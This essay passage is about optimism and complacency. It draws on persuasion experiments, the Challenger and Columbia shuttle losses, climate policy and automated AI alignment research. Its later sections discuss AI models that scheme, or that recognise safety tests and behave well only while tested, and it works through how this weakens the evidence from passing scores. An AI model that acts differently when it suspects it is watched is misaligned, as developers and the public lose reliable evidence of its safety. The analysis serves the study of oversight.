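Roniger asked readers to treat the results with caution. It was a first study of this kind, done in one summer, and it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Roniger also had trouble choosing between statistical methods. Only one article represented each emotion, and the articles differed in other ways too. The experiment assigned people to articles and then asked about their feelings and beliefs, so explanations based on fear or belief in regulation are less secure than the comparisons between articles.

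The regulation result has two further limits. All three articles described the danger, so their shared advantage over the control group may come from readers learning about it, regardless of tone. With about 300 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.23 or more. It would probably have missed a difference between the hopeful and fearful articles as small as the average effect in the climate experiments.

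### Praise for AI and demand for rules

Roniger's hopeful article expressed hope about controlling AI. Companies and governments more often express hope about what AI will do for people, which could weaken support for precaution. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested one version of this with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could save energy and speed up the move away from fossil fuels. Others read that AI's energy use rivalled that of whole countries, and a control group read neither.

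The positive message made people's view of AI's effect on the environment 21 points more favourable on a scale from −100 to 100, and the negative message made it 29 points less favourable. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less.

| | Belief that AI will help the environment | Support for regulating AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Positive message | +20.5 | −4.2 |
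| Negative message | −29.4 | +5.4 |

In both directions, support for regulation moved by about a fifth as much as optimism did. According to the paper's abstract, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the main result does not fully support this. Support fell by 4.2 points, and a drop at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if the messages had no effect, which misses the usual 5% standard. The drop met that standard only among people who received the positive message from a journalist, where it was 6.0 points. The increase in support after the negative message also met the standard.

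Even people who read the praise wanted more regulation on the whole. The praise lowered average support by 4 points, from about 42 in the control group to about 37 on the same scale. It raised support for subsidising heating and cooling systems that use AI by 15 points. Positive messages may therefore do more to increase support for publicly funding a technology than to reduce support for regulating it. However, energy use is a modest danger, and the experiment can't show how people would respond to good news about a technology they thought might kill them.

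Many people who have high hopes for AI also want more regulation of it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, 65% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. That share was 83% among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative and 43% among those who expected it to be very positive.

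Only 7% of the sample, about 93 people, were that optimistic, so percentages for this group could easily be off by ten points in either direction. Of these, 53% thought the amount of regulation was about right. Optimists in this survey were clearly less worried about regulation than pessimists, but a large minority still wanted more of it. Some of that minority may have been conditional optimists, who expected AI to go well because they expected governments to step in. The published results do not distinguish them from people who thought AI would go well anyway and wanted rules for some lesser reason.

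People's views about medicine are better evidence that optimism about AI can coexist with support for precaution. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 65% wanted more regulation, so at least 22% of the sample must have held both views.

### Which dangers move people

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which dangers would make people push for regulation by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

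Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to connect an unprecedented disaster with their own lives. They did not examine these explanations in the test.

Its method also limits the conclusion. Participants had to choose between messages, so the results show how the messages ranked but not how many people each would persuade. Nobody had to sign or send anything, so the study didn't test whether the messages lead to action. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, and they argue for mobilising the public,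 though that gives them no obvious reason to prefer one theme.

In focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues, people cared deeply about losing their jobs but rarely thought of politics as the answer, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message about jobs may therefore arouse strong concern without leading to a petition, unless it also gives people a reason to think a petition would help. The researchers did not vary that part of the message separately.

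### How much optimism improves performance

William James thought that confidence would get the climber in his example across a gap. In *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015) quote him as an early believer in the power of optimism, then test that belief. In their experiments, optimism meant expecting to do well at a task. This is closer to efficacy than to a forecast about the world, because it concerns the result of one's own effort.

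Participants in one study first recommended how optimistic people should be in different situations. In one scenario, a woman called Jane had just invested in a business, and her true chance of success was 65%. Participants recommended more optimism when she needed motivation to work hard than when she had to make decisions that depended on her chances. Most people seem to favor judging the odds realistically when making a decision and being confident when carrying it out.

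The researchers then gave people false feedback at random to make them more or less optimistic. After a practice test, for example, they told some participants to expect 70% on the real one and others to expect 30%. Different people, who knew about the feedback, predicted how each group would score.

| Task | Score of the more optimistic group | Score of the less optimistic group | Scores that observers predicted |
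|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages from photographs | 42.7% | 39.4% | 60.7% and 46.5% |
| Mathematics, online | 45.3% | 44.0% | 67.3% and 54.9% |
| Mathematics, in person | 54.4% | 54.0% | 75.6% and 46.7% |
| Finding Waldo in crowded pictures | 5.6 out of 12 | 5.3 out of 12 | 8.1 and 6.1 out of 12 |

The optimistic groups did slightly better each time, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The observers expected gaps several times as large. In another mathematics experiment, the less optimistic group did better, apparently because it happened to include people who were better at mathematics.

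Optimism did have one clear effect, which was to make people search longer. In the Waldo task, where they could give up whenever they liked, the optimistic group averaged 15.0 minutes and the less optimistic group 12.4. Taking the averages at face value, the extra time yielded only about one more Waldo for every nine minutes of searching, compared with one about every two and a half minutes for the less optimistic group, presumably because people found the easy ones first.

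This supports the claim that hope builds stamina, at least over fifteen minutes, and weakens the claim that confidence improves performance. Spending 20% more time could matter a great deal in a search where most of the value lies in the last and hardest discovery, but it would be wasted on a hopeless line of research. The experiments also used tasks in which nerves probably matter little, so confidence might still help someone like James's climber, who needs steady legs.

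### The cost of pleasant daydreams

Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter (2001) distinguish two things that people often call optimism. Expectations are judgements of how likely something is, while free fantasies are images of the future that come to mind regardless of how likely it is. Someone can daydream happily about an outcome they do not expect.

In her earlier research, people with more positive fantasies tended to do worse. Students with the rosiest daydreams about someone they liked were less likely to start a relationship with that person in the next five months. Results were similar for people looking for work, recovering from hip surgery or trying to lose weight. People with more positive fantasies also applied for fewer jobs and studied for fewer hours.

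Those findings were correlations, so Kappes and Oettingen induced the fantasies in experiments, reported in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (2011). In one, 164 women at an American university imagined wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined how much everyone admired them, while the others questioned whether the shoes were really so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure (the higher figure in a reading), used as a sign of readiness for effort, fell by 1.7 points in the first group and barely changed in the second. Three other experiments compared positive fantasies with negative or neutral ones, or with fantasies about less pressing needs, and also found that positive fantasies reduced energy.

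The fall of under two points is small, as Kappes and Oettingen acknowledge, and daydreaming about shoes is very different from daydreaming about saving the world. Their explanation is still plausible. An idealised daydream lets people enjoy success in advance and leaves out the obstacles, so it gives them no cue to prepare for hard work. In a later review, *From Feeling Good to Doing Good*, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2019) write that indulging in such fantasies makes people feel happy and accomplished but less likely to get what they want.

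This complicates the philosophers' case for hope. Chignell defines hope partly as a disposition to dwell on an outcome as possible, and Bovens recommends picturing the outcome. If people picture only success, hope may reduce their effort instead of supporting it. The danger is smaller for someone who also pictures the obstacles, like the hopeful cancer patient who keeps a second plan in case the drug fails.

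Oettingen's remedy is to contrast the wish with the obstacles to it. Oettingen, Janetzke and colleagues (2005), in *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals*, found that people who do this commit to a goal if they expect to succeed and hold back if they doubt it. The technique makes effort depend on what people expect it to achieve, rather than making everyone try harder, which is sensible if their estimates are good. Someone who believes that a tiny improvement in humanity's chances is worth a career would need to take care, because her small chance of personally making the difference may feel like a reason to hold back even when the stakes justify going on.

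### Researchers, engineers and regulators

Most of this evidence comes from students or members of the public who spent a few minutes on a message or a task. It is a much weaker guide to how people who build AI systems, test them or write the rules for them will act.

One difference is that researchers studying the public usually treat more concern, support or effort as success, while safety work also depends on good judgement. A safety researcher has to choose a promising problem, an engineer has to notice a fault, and a regulator has to judge whether a company's evidence is good enough. More enthusiasm doesn't help if it makes their judgement worse. The climate and AI experiments did not test whether hope or fear made people better at recognising a danger. Tenney and colleagues measured accuracy, but on puzzles, where the participants had no stake in a comforting answer.

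Professionals also combine the two roles that ordinary people wanted to keep apart when they advised Jane. An engineer may have to make a system work and also decide whether it is safe. These experiments do not show whether someone can be optimistic for the first job and stop being optimistic for the second.

Specialists also start with different beliefs from the public. A reader who has never thought about AI risk may base her whole estimate on one article, while a researcher with years of her own evidence would probably discount the article. Salaries, deadlines and colleagues' opinions could influence the researcher far more than any message. A short experiment on the public could therefore overstate how much an article affects specialists and miss larger pressures towards optimism at work.

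People who choose to work on catastrophic risks are also unusual. Trippenbach and colleagues remark that early warnings of mortal danger moved the AI safety community to act, although similar warnings ranked last when they tested the public. Climate activists might be a closer match for safety researchers, but only one of the 46 studies in the climate meta-analysis examined them. The survey that Greenberg discussed with Rodriguez covered people in AI safety, but it was mainly about strain.

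Regulators could draw the wrong lesson from the finding about efficacy. Citizens may support a rule because an article convinced them it will work. The official who writes the rule has to find out whether it will, and her confidence is not evidence that it will. A campaign that raised public confidence in a useless inspection scheme would score well in these experiments without making anyone safer.

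In a more useful experiment, researchers would give teams of engineers the same AI system with hidden faults. The researchers could tell some teams that the system was probably safe, others that it was probably dangerous, and others that its safety depended on what they found. They could then count the faults each team discovered, the false alarms it raised and the hours it kept looking.

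## How optimism turns into complacency

Optimism usually turns into complacency through small decisions that each seem reasonable to the people making them. Nobody seems to have tested this in an experiment, but accident investigators have reconstructed something close to one. In the early 1980s, NASA's managers regularly described the Space Shuttle as extremely safe, and official records show in detail how the agency then treated the faults it found. Few of the people involved were careless.

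### A clean record taken as proof

The shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. The working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and management at 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

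Before the accident, shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss, which strengthened the belief that they were safe. But if the chance of disaster on each flight is 1 in 100, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row is

0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79.

If the chance of failure is 1 in 100,000, the probability of this safe record is almost 1. The record therefore favours management's figure by a factor of only about 1.27. Someone who started out thinking the two figures equally likely should then have been 56% confident in management's. For the record to favour it by 20 to 1, NASA would have needed about 300 safe flights, more than twice as many as the shuttle ever made.

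The record was also compatible with much worse odds. A later NASA study, reported by the space news site collectSPACE, put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, the last of which was Challenger's. On those odds, the 24 safe flights before it had about a 7% chance of happening. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell substantially only after accidents had exposed them.

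The 24 flights had produced warnings. On several, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals between the segments of the booster rockets. Officials noted that the erosion on one flight had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman thought this misused the term, because NASA had not designed the rings to erode at all. If a new bridge carries its expected load and a crack runs a third of the way through a beam, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

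In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan recalls that it at first looked as though "amoral, calculating managers" had ignored the danger. When she studied the records, she found people following their organisation's procedures. She called what had happened the normalisation of deviance, the process by which people in an organisation come to accept departures from its standards as normal.

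In the space shuttle program, complacency began when engineers first saw damage that the design should have ruled out and concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), that decision set a precedent. People took later damage of the same kind as evidence that the shuttle was behaving as predicted, and each time worse damage did no harm, they accepted a wider range of it.

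In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings seemed less alarming at the time than they did afterwards. A flight with O-ring damage was often followed by flights with little or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Some damage happened in unusual conditions, such as record cold, that engineers did not expect to recur. Other damage happened so often that it became routine. NASA also had a schedule to keep and needed Congress to renew its funding each year. Senior reviewers relied on analyses by the project teams they were reviewing, an arrangement Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Everybody knew about the O-rings, but the people responsible for oversight had no independent way to see how serious the problem was.

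Feynman compared launching with known faults to playing Russian roulette. The Columbia board objected that a roulette player knows he may be about to die, while NASA's staff judged each launch separately and thought its risk acceptable. The staff sometimes stopped flying for months when they found a fault that could clearly destroy a shuttle, but they were complacent about dangers they had reclassified as minor.

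NASA made the same mistake again. In 1995 an advisory panel called the shuttle "mature and reliable", according to AIChE's *Self evaluation tool*, a training document for engineers. Insulating foam had been breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the shuttle for years, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. After an unusually large piece broke off in October 2002, managers gave the incident a lower classification than earlier ones. They set the deadline for dealing with it after the next launch, then postponed it until after the following one, which was Columbia's. Foam damaged Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke apart on the way home, killing another crew of seven.

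Harry Jones instead argues, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, that the shuttle's design was too dangerous from the start, since it put the crew beside the rockets rather than above them and gave them no way to escape during launch. On this view, a better safety culture could have prevented some accidents but not all. Jones and Vaughan can both be right. An honest estimate of the risk might have led NASA to choose a safer design and take the eroded seals more seriously.

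People inside an organisation can notice this complacency when the definition of failure becomes looser after something goes wrong. America's aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, and NASA at first required sample engines to run for twice the time it wanted to certify. When blades cracked in the shuttle's main engines, NASA dropped that requirement and set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. Some then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and Feynman remarked that no engine had ever failed by that definition.

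### Waiting for a remedy

People can also neglect a danger they fully acknowledge, because they expect a future invention to deal with it. *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (McLaren and Markusson, 2020) describes this as a recurring pattern in climate policy. It divides the history of that policy into five periods, each with its own way of stating the goal and its own promising technologies.

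| Climate summit | How governments framed the goal | Technologies that people expected to help |
|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stabilise greenhouse gases | Nuclear power, energy efficiency, forests that absorb carbon |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Cut emissions by a percentage | Cleaner fuels, efficiency, capturing carbon at power plants |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Limit the concentration of carbon dioxide | Carbon capture, including at plants that burn crops or wood |
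| Durban, 2011, and Doha, 2012 | Stay within a total carbon budget | Removing carbon from the air, mainly by burning plants and capturing the carbon |
| Paris, 2015 | Limit the rise in temperature | More ways of removing carbon, and perhaps reflecting sunlight |

The promise of carbon capture delayed the move away from fossil fuels. Its supporters said it could cut emissions from fossil-fuel power plants by up to 90%. Economists included it in their models because it let them meet a climate target more cheaply, with a slower move away from coal. In practice, it made little progress beyond research facilities. Meanwhile, the promise that new plants would be "ready" for carbon capture made it easier to keep building fossil-fuel plants.

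A model that minimizes total cost tends to delay emissions cuts. Suppose preventing a tonne of emissions costs $50 today, and removing a tonne from the air in 40 years will cost $200. With future costs discounted by 5% a year, the later removal costs only $28 in today's terms, so the cheapest plan is to wait. This is sensible if the removal technology is certain to work. But if there is an even chance that it won't, and the tonne would then do $100 of damage in today's terms, waiting has an expected cost of about $64, and acting now is cheaper.

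McLaren and Markusson allow that scientists and modellers often made these promises in good faith. They argue that each new promise competes with better-tested measures for money and makes those measures seem less urgent, which is their answer to the objection that past delays make inventive new remedies more necessary. But we can't tell from the history whether governments would have done more without the promises, and most of the national examples come from Britain. Some promised technologies, such as solar power, have arrived.

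AI safety has a similar promise. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would try to solve superintelligence alignment within four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, described the plan in a podcast interview, AXRP's *24* (2023). The team would build a trustworthy AI researcher of about human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike told 80,000 Hours that this was "pretty likely going to work", partly because checking research is easier than producing it.

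Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, doubt that this holds for the research that matters most. People can check whether a program runs, but deciding whether an experiment shows that a future AI system will be safe requires judgement, and experts may share blind spots. Training AI systems to produce research that people approve of makes this worse, because the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in safety research people might discover them only after developers had released a dangerous system.

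They also warn against counting related evidence as independent. In an invented example, a developer thinks a new system is equally likely to be safe or scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). A safe system would pass all ten of the developer's studies, while a scheming one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, ten passes leave only about a 0.1% chance that the system is scheming. But all ten may rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a scheming system would pass every study if it were wrong, the chance of scheming after ten passes is still about 9%. Passing a hundred more studies based on the same theory would barely reduce that chance.

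Defenders of the plan can point to real progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI researchers built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception and flattery. The AI researchers could see their scores on several benchmarks but not the test questions, and they did not know about one further benchmark. In all ten cases, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one.

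Experienced human researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten problems, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison was uneven because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Another version of the paper, more modestly titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cautions that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about that kind of research, so the two papers largely agree. AI systems may also be worse at safety work than expected. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

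Leike, now at Anthropic, remains hopeful. His January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* argues that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". But Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him insisting that people must "actually keep doing the work". It also cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith expresses a similar view in the subtitle of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which says there is "a real shot" but there are also "a lot of ways we can fail".

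Using AI for safety research becomes complacent when developers drop or postpone work they could do now because they count on AI to do it later. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post, warns that handing research over to AI might seem fine at first, and that it would then be "easy to get complacent". Developers are relying too much on AI's future help if they have no plan for it coming late, or if their plan depends on another promise.

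### Forecasts from people with a stake

Feynman suggested that NASA's managers gave such a low figure for the risk either because they sincerely believed it or because they wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding. Jones adds that the shuttle was politically unpopular, and that NASA won support by greatly exaggerating how often it would fly and how much money it would save. In one safety study, the records showed that boosters of this type failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA decided to assume a rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000.

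Estimates of the risk that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail also varied by source. NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000, engineers at the company that built the engines at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at the Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. The two lowest estimates came from the people with the most to gain from the engines' good reputation. The consultant had no such stake but may still have been too pessimistic. The main engines caused neither of the two losses in 135 flights. The chance of having no engine-caused losses in that many flights would be only 26% if the risk were 1 in 100 per flight, and about 7% if it were 2 in 100.

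Interests can distort forecasts even if nobody lies. When people honestly estimate the prospects of a new technology, the most optimistic are the most likely to found companies or invest in them. Journalists and officials then consult these people because they know the technology best, so the average forecast that the public hears will be too high.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that forecasts about AI are unusually hard to correct. Ordinary hype ends when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so nobody can check the promise in the meantime. The promise attracts investment, which makes the predicted future look more likely and attracts further investment. Progress has made the paper's doubts about the technical feasibility of artificial general intelligence outdated. That does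 not weaken its argument about checking, because a technology can be real and powerful while its promoters' claims about who will benefit or how safe it will be remain untested.

People can also benefit from warning about a danger. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that talk of existential risk lets investors present themselves as guardians of humanity and treat extreme risk-taking as a duty. A company can use the same warning to argue that it should build a dangerous technology before somebody less responsible does. Organisations that campaign against a danger need donors to take it seriously, and scholars who study a particular harm have reason to want governments to prioritise it.

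*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts, one each from MIRI, Marc Andreessen and DAIR, a research institute that focuses on the harm AI does now, especially to marginalised people. It concludes that each kind of story narrows the policies that seem possible. People who fear extinction call for central control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critics of present-day AI come to think reform is futile.

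Three texts cannot show how much such stories influence governments. The paper also overstates its case by grouping MIRI with those who treat AI's course as settled. MIRI asks governments to build an "off switch", which assumes they could use it. Still, Oldenburg and Papyshev are right to examine alarming forecasts as closely as cheerful ones.

Knowing a forecaster's interests helps people decide how closely to check a forecast, but not whether it is false. A statement that goes against the speaker's interests deserves more trust, though it can be hard to tell whether it does. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic's own staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but argues that the larger problem remains. This admission could hurt a company that sells AI, or it could help one that wants a reputation for candour. A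 forecast is more clearly suspect when no date or measurement could prove it wrong and the forecaster profits as long as others believe it.

### Reassuring test results

One way to check forecasts made by people with a stake in the outcome is to test the technology. This works well for a rubber seal, which burns the same way whether or not anybody is watching, but an AI system may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it.

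In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests. But the system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, reported more signs that the new model detected when it was being tested. In December, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news page carried a report that, according to OpenAI, newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

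Test awareness weakens the evidence because a dangerous model that recognises a test can pass by behaving well until the test is over. For example, suppose a safe model passes a certain test 95% of the time, while a dangerous one passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test and always passes if it does. Before the test, the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous.

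| How often a dangerous model recognises the test | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a model is dangerous after it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 5% |
| Half the time | 60% | 14% |
| 90% of the time | 92% | 19% |

In the first case, a pass cuts the developer's estimate of the danger to a quarter of what it was. In the last case, a pass barely lowers the estimate, although the model's score looks just as good.

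Comparing two models has the same problem. If the older model recognises 20% of tests and misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real, testers will see it misbehave 4% of the time. A newer model that recognises half the tests will produce the same 4% if it misbehaves in 8% of the situations it takes to be real. The two models could therefore score the same even though the newer one misbehaves 60% more often when it takes a situation to be real.

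The scores could also be equal because the two models behave equally well. A model may recognise a test and still act as it would have anyway, so awareness alone is no evidence of bad intentions, but it does mean that a good score rules out less than it seems to. Unchanged scores should therefore reassure developers less if signs of awareness have increased. Developers can get better evidence by making tests more realistic and by comparing a model's behaviour when it seems to suspect a test with its behaviour when it doesn't. They also need to look for awareness that the model never mentions, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude Opus 4.6.

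### When confidence is earned

Past success can sometimes justify confidence. People board airliners because aviation has a long record of safe flights and careful accident investigation. The shuttle programme also earned some confidence through its flight software. The engineers who wrote it checked each line, then larger sections, then the whole system. A separate group then tested the software as a suspicious customer would, and any error it found counted as serious. Such errors turned up only about six times in all the programming done for the shuttle. Feynman thought this checking system was of the highest quality.

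Feynman also had some evidence that the main engines were improving. They had 16 serious problems in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half and three in the second. If the engines had not improved, the chance of so few problems in the second half would have been about 1%. He still thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or about a 1 in 500 chance per engine per mission.

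A record of success can justify relaxing a precaution if the record is long enough for the risk in question. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure risk much above 3 in *n*. The shuttle's 24 safe flights could rule out only a risk above about 12% per flight. To show that the risk was below 1 in 1,000, NASA would have needed about 3,000 safe flights.

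Nobody can wait for that many trials of something that could cause a catastrophe, so most of the confidence has to come from other evidence. Engineers can test the parts separately, find out why earlier faults occurred and confirm that a repair removed the cause. People who don't depend on the project for money or promotion can search for faults. If they find none, that is stronger evidence of safety when they have also found faults planted to test them. The definition of failure must stay the same throughout. Developers can also gather evidence by releasing a technology in stages, as long as they can stop if something goes wrong.

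Once such evidence exists, keeping the precaution may do harm. If a safety measure costs 10 a year and good evidence shows that it prevents only a 0.2% yearly risk of losing 1,000, it saves an expected 2 and wastes 8 that could be spent on reducing a greater danger. NASA found unexpected faults on every mission, and if it had grounded the fleet for each one, the shuttle would never have flown. Work on harmless faults would also have taken time that its engineers needed for the O-rings.

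Needless caution could do harm in AI too. Chen and colleagues estimate that an automated researcher costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. A ban on using AI for any safety research would deprive researchers of this help even on well-understood problems, where they can use hidden tests to check whether a method works.

Pessimistic forecasts can also be badly wrong. According to Jones, one analysis of the Apollo moon programme put its chance of success below 5%, and NASA's chief stopped such work because he feared that the numbers "could do irreparable harm". Apollo then lost no astronauts in space. If NASA had taken the forecast as final, it might never have tried. But Jones thinks early awareness of the danger was a large part of why Apollo succeeded, because it made engineers design and check everything with great care. Apollo's success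 then made risk analysis seem unnecessary, and NASA designed the shuttle largely without it.

Apollo's success did not justify the same confidence in the shuttle, a new vehicle whose crew had no way to escape during launch. Feynman made a similar criticism of managers who wanted to cut back the shuttle's software tests, because even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another. He thought that if NASA wanted to save money, it should ask for fewer changes and test each one as thoroughly as before. AI developers replace their models much more often than NASA replaced its spacecraft. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, methods that work on models weaker than people may not work on stronger ones, so developers would have to re-establish much of their confidence with each new model.

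## Conditional optimism in Romer, Crawford and Danaher

Conditional optimists think people can be ambitious about technology without the complacency that helped destroy two space shuttles. In *Conditional Optimism*, the economist Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for his theory of technological progress, compares a complacent optimist to a child waiting for presents. He compares a conditional optimist to a child planning a treehouse, who thinks that if she gets some wood and nails and persuades other kids to help, they "can end up with something really cool". The writer Jason Crawford and the philosopher John Danaher defend similar views.

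### What the condition has to specify

"It will go well if we do the right things" can easily be an empty statement. If "the right things" means whatever makes things go well, the statement is true by definition. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone, could agree with it. It rules out fatalism, because it implies that what people do matters, but it gives no guidance on what to do or expect.

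The treehouse plan is better because the child can check whether she has wood and nails before anyone starts building. A condition such as "if people are careful enough" can't be checked in advance, because nobody can tell how much care is enough until the danger has passed. The child also knows who has to help her, but she hasn't considered how likely the other kids are to agree or what she will do if they refuse.

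Conditional optimism has real content only if it covers all of this: the condition, who must meet it, how likely they are to do so, and what follows if they don't. The simple model of effort shows why the last two matter. Let p1 again be the chance of a good outcome if people make the effort and p0 the chance if they don't, and let q be the chance that they make it. The overall chance of a good outcome is then

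q × p1 + (1 − q) × p0.

Suppose two people both put p1 at 0.9 and p0 at 0.2. One thinks there is a 90% chance that people will make the effort, so her overall forecast is 0.83. The other puts that chance at 5%, so his is about 0.24. Both can honestly say that things will go well if people do what is needed, but she is an optimist and he expects failure. He also has more reason to work on raising p0, for example by preparing for an emergency, because he thinks people probably won't make the effort.

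### Romer's growth theory and carbon tax

Romer coined the phrase "conditional optimism" in 2016 after discussing a paper by Martin Stuermer and Gregor Schwerhoff on natural resources. Over two centuries, annual extraction grew a hundredfold to a thousandfold, yet prices showed no long-run tendency to rise. Romer insists that somebody had to invent each better method of extraction, even though these methods arrived so readily that they seemed free.

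Older theories of growth took technological progress as given, so a good policy could make people richer but could not make technology keep improving faster. In Romer's theory, progress is "endogenous", meaning that it comes from what people do inside the economy, and policy can affect how much they do and what they aim at. Suppose one reform makes everyone 5% richer once, and another raises growth from 2% to 2.5% a year. The first still leaves people 5% richer a century later, while the second leaves them 28% richer than they would have been after fifty years and 63% richer after a hundred. Romer therefore thinks the theory makes policy matter more and does not justify complacency.

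Policy can also encourage the wrong inventions. Companies that burn fossil fuel don't pay for the damage their emissions do, so the fuel is too cheap, and inventions that make it even cheaper do harm. Romer would start with a very low tax on greenhouse gases and commit to raising it gradually but inexorably, instead of imposing a steep tax once, as textbooks recommend. If innovators know that the tax is coming, they will start looking now for ways to give people what they want without emissions, instead of cheaper ways to extract fuel. Romer wants people to avoid paying the tax, and eventually it would be so high that no one would pay it or mind it.

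An invented example shows how a low tax could have a large effect. Suppose the tax is $2 a tonne this year and rises by $4 every year. An investor who discounts future costs by 5% a year is considering a power plant that would run for thirty years with steady emissions.

| What the investor expects | Constant tax that would cost her as much |
|---|---|
| The tax rises on schedule for thirty years | $46 a tonne |
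| An even chance that a new government abolishes it after four years | $24 a tonne |
| A new government will certainly abolish it after four years | Under $2 a tonne |

If she trusts the schedule, a $2 tax affects her decision as much as a $46 tax would. But nearly all of that effect comes from the promised increases, and Romer doesn't explain how a government could bind its successors. The promise is easy to make because the tax starts low and later politicians would have to impose the higher rates. A known schedule also gives oil well owners a reason to sell more while the tax is still low.

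Romer is confident because he thinks the history of resource prices shows that small incentives can produce a lot of innovation. Companies kept improving their extraction methods even without a realistic prospect of higher prices. This is good evidence that people can fairly easily find new ways to extract resources. It is weaker evidence that a small tax would redirect their efforts, because people who innovate for modest rewards may carry on when those rewards shrink a little.

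In the 1970s the Club of Rome warned that economic growth had limits and that the world was running out of fossil fuel. Romer thinks the real problem is that the world has far too much of it, and he suspects the group exaggerated because it believed that pessimism spurs people to act. He grants this belief "a grain of truth" but is confident that pessimism is more likely to foster denial, procrastination and apathy, while conditional optimism "brings out the best in us". He cites no studies, and the climate experiments support him at best partly, since bad news sometimes motivated people more than good news did. He also recommends his own message partly for its effect on the public, which is how he suspects the Club of Rome chose its forecast. At one point he promises that the change will be "so easy that looking back it will seem painless", which sounds more like complacent optimism, the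 attitude he compares to a child waiting for presents.

Still, his carbon tax is a real condition, because anyone can check whether a government has passed one. He wanted the United States to go first and was "willing to bet" that other countries would then follow more readily than most people think, but he admitted that getting the United States to lead would be difficult. Ten years later, the United States has no national carbon tax, and he gave no advice in the essay for that case.

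Romer also states the condition more generally, saying that policies should guide innovation "toward discoveries that are beneficial and away from discoveries that are harmful". This version is much less informative, because nobody would object to it and a government would still have to find out which discoveries are which. A government can measure greenhouse gases in tonnes, but it has no such unit for the risk from an engineered virus or an AI system.

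### Crawford's solutionism

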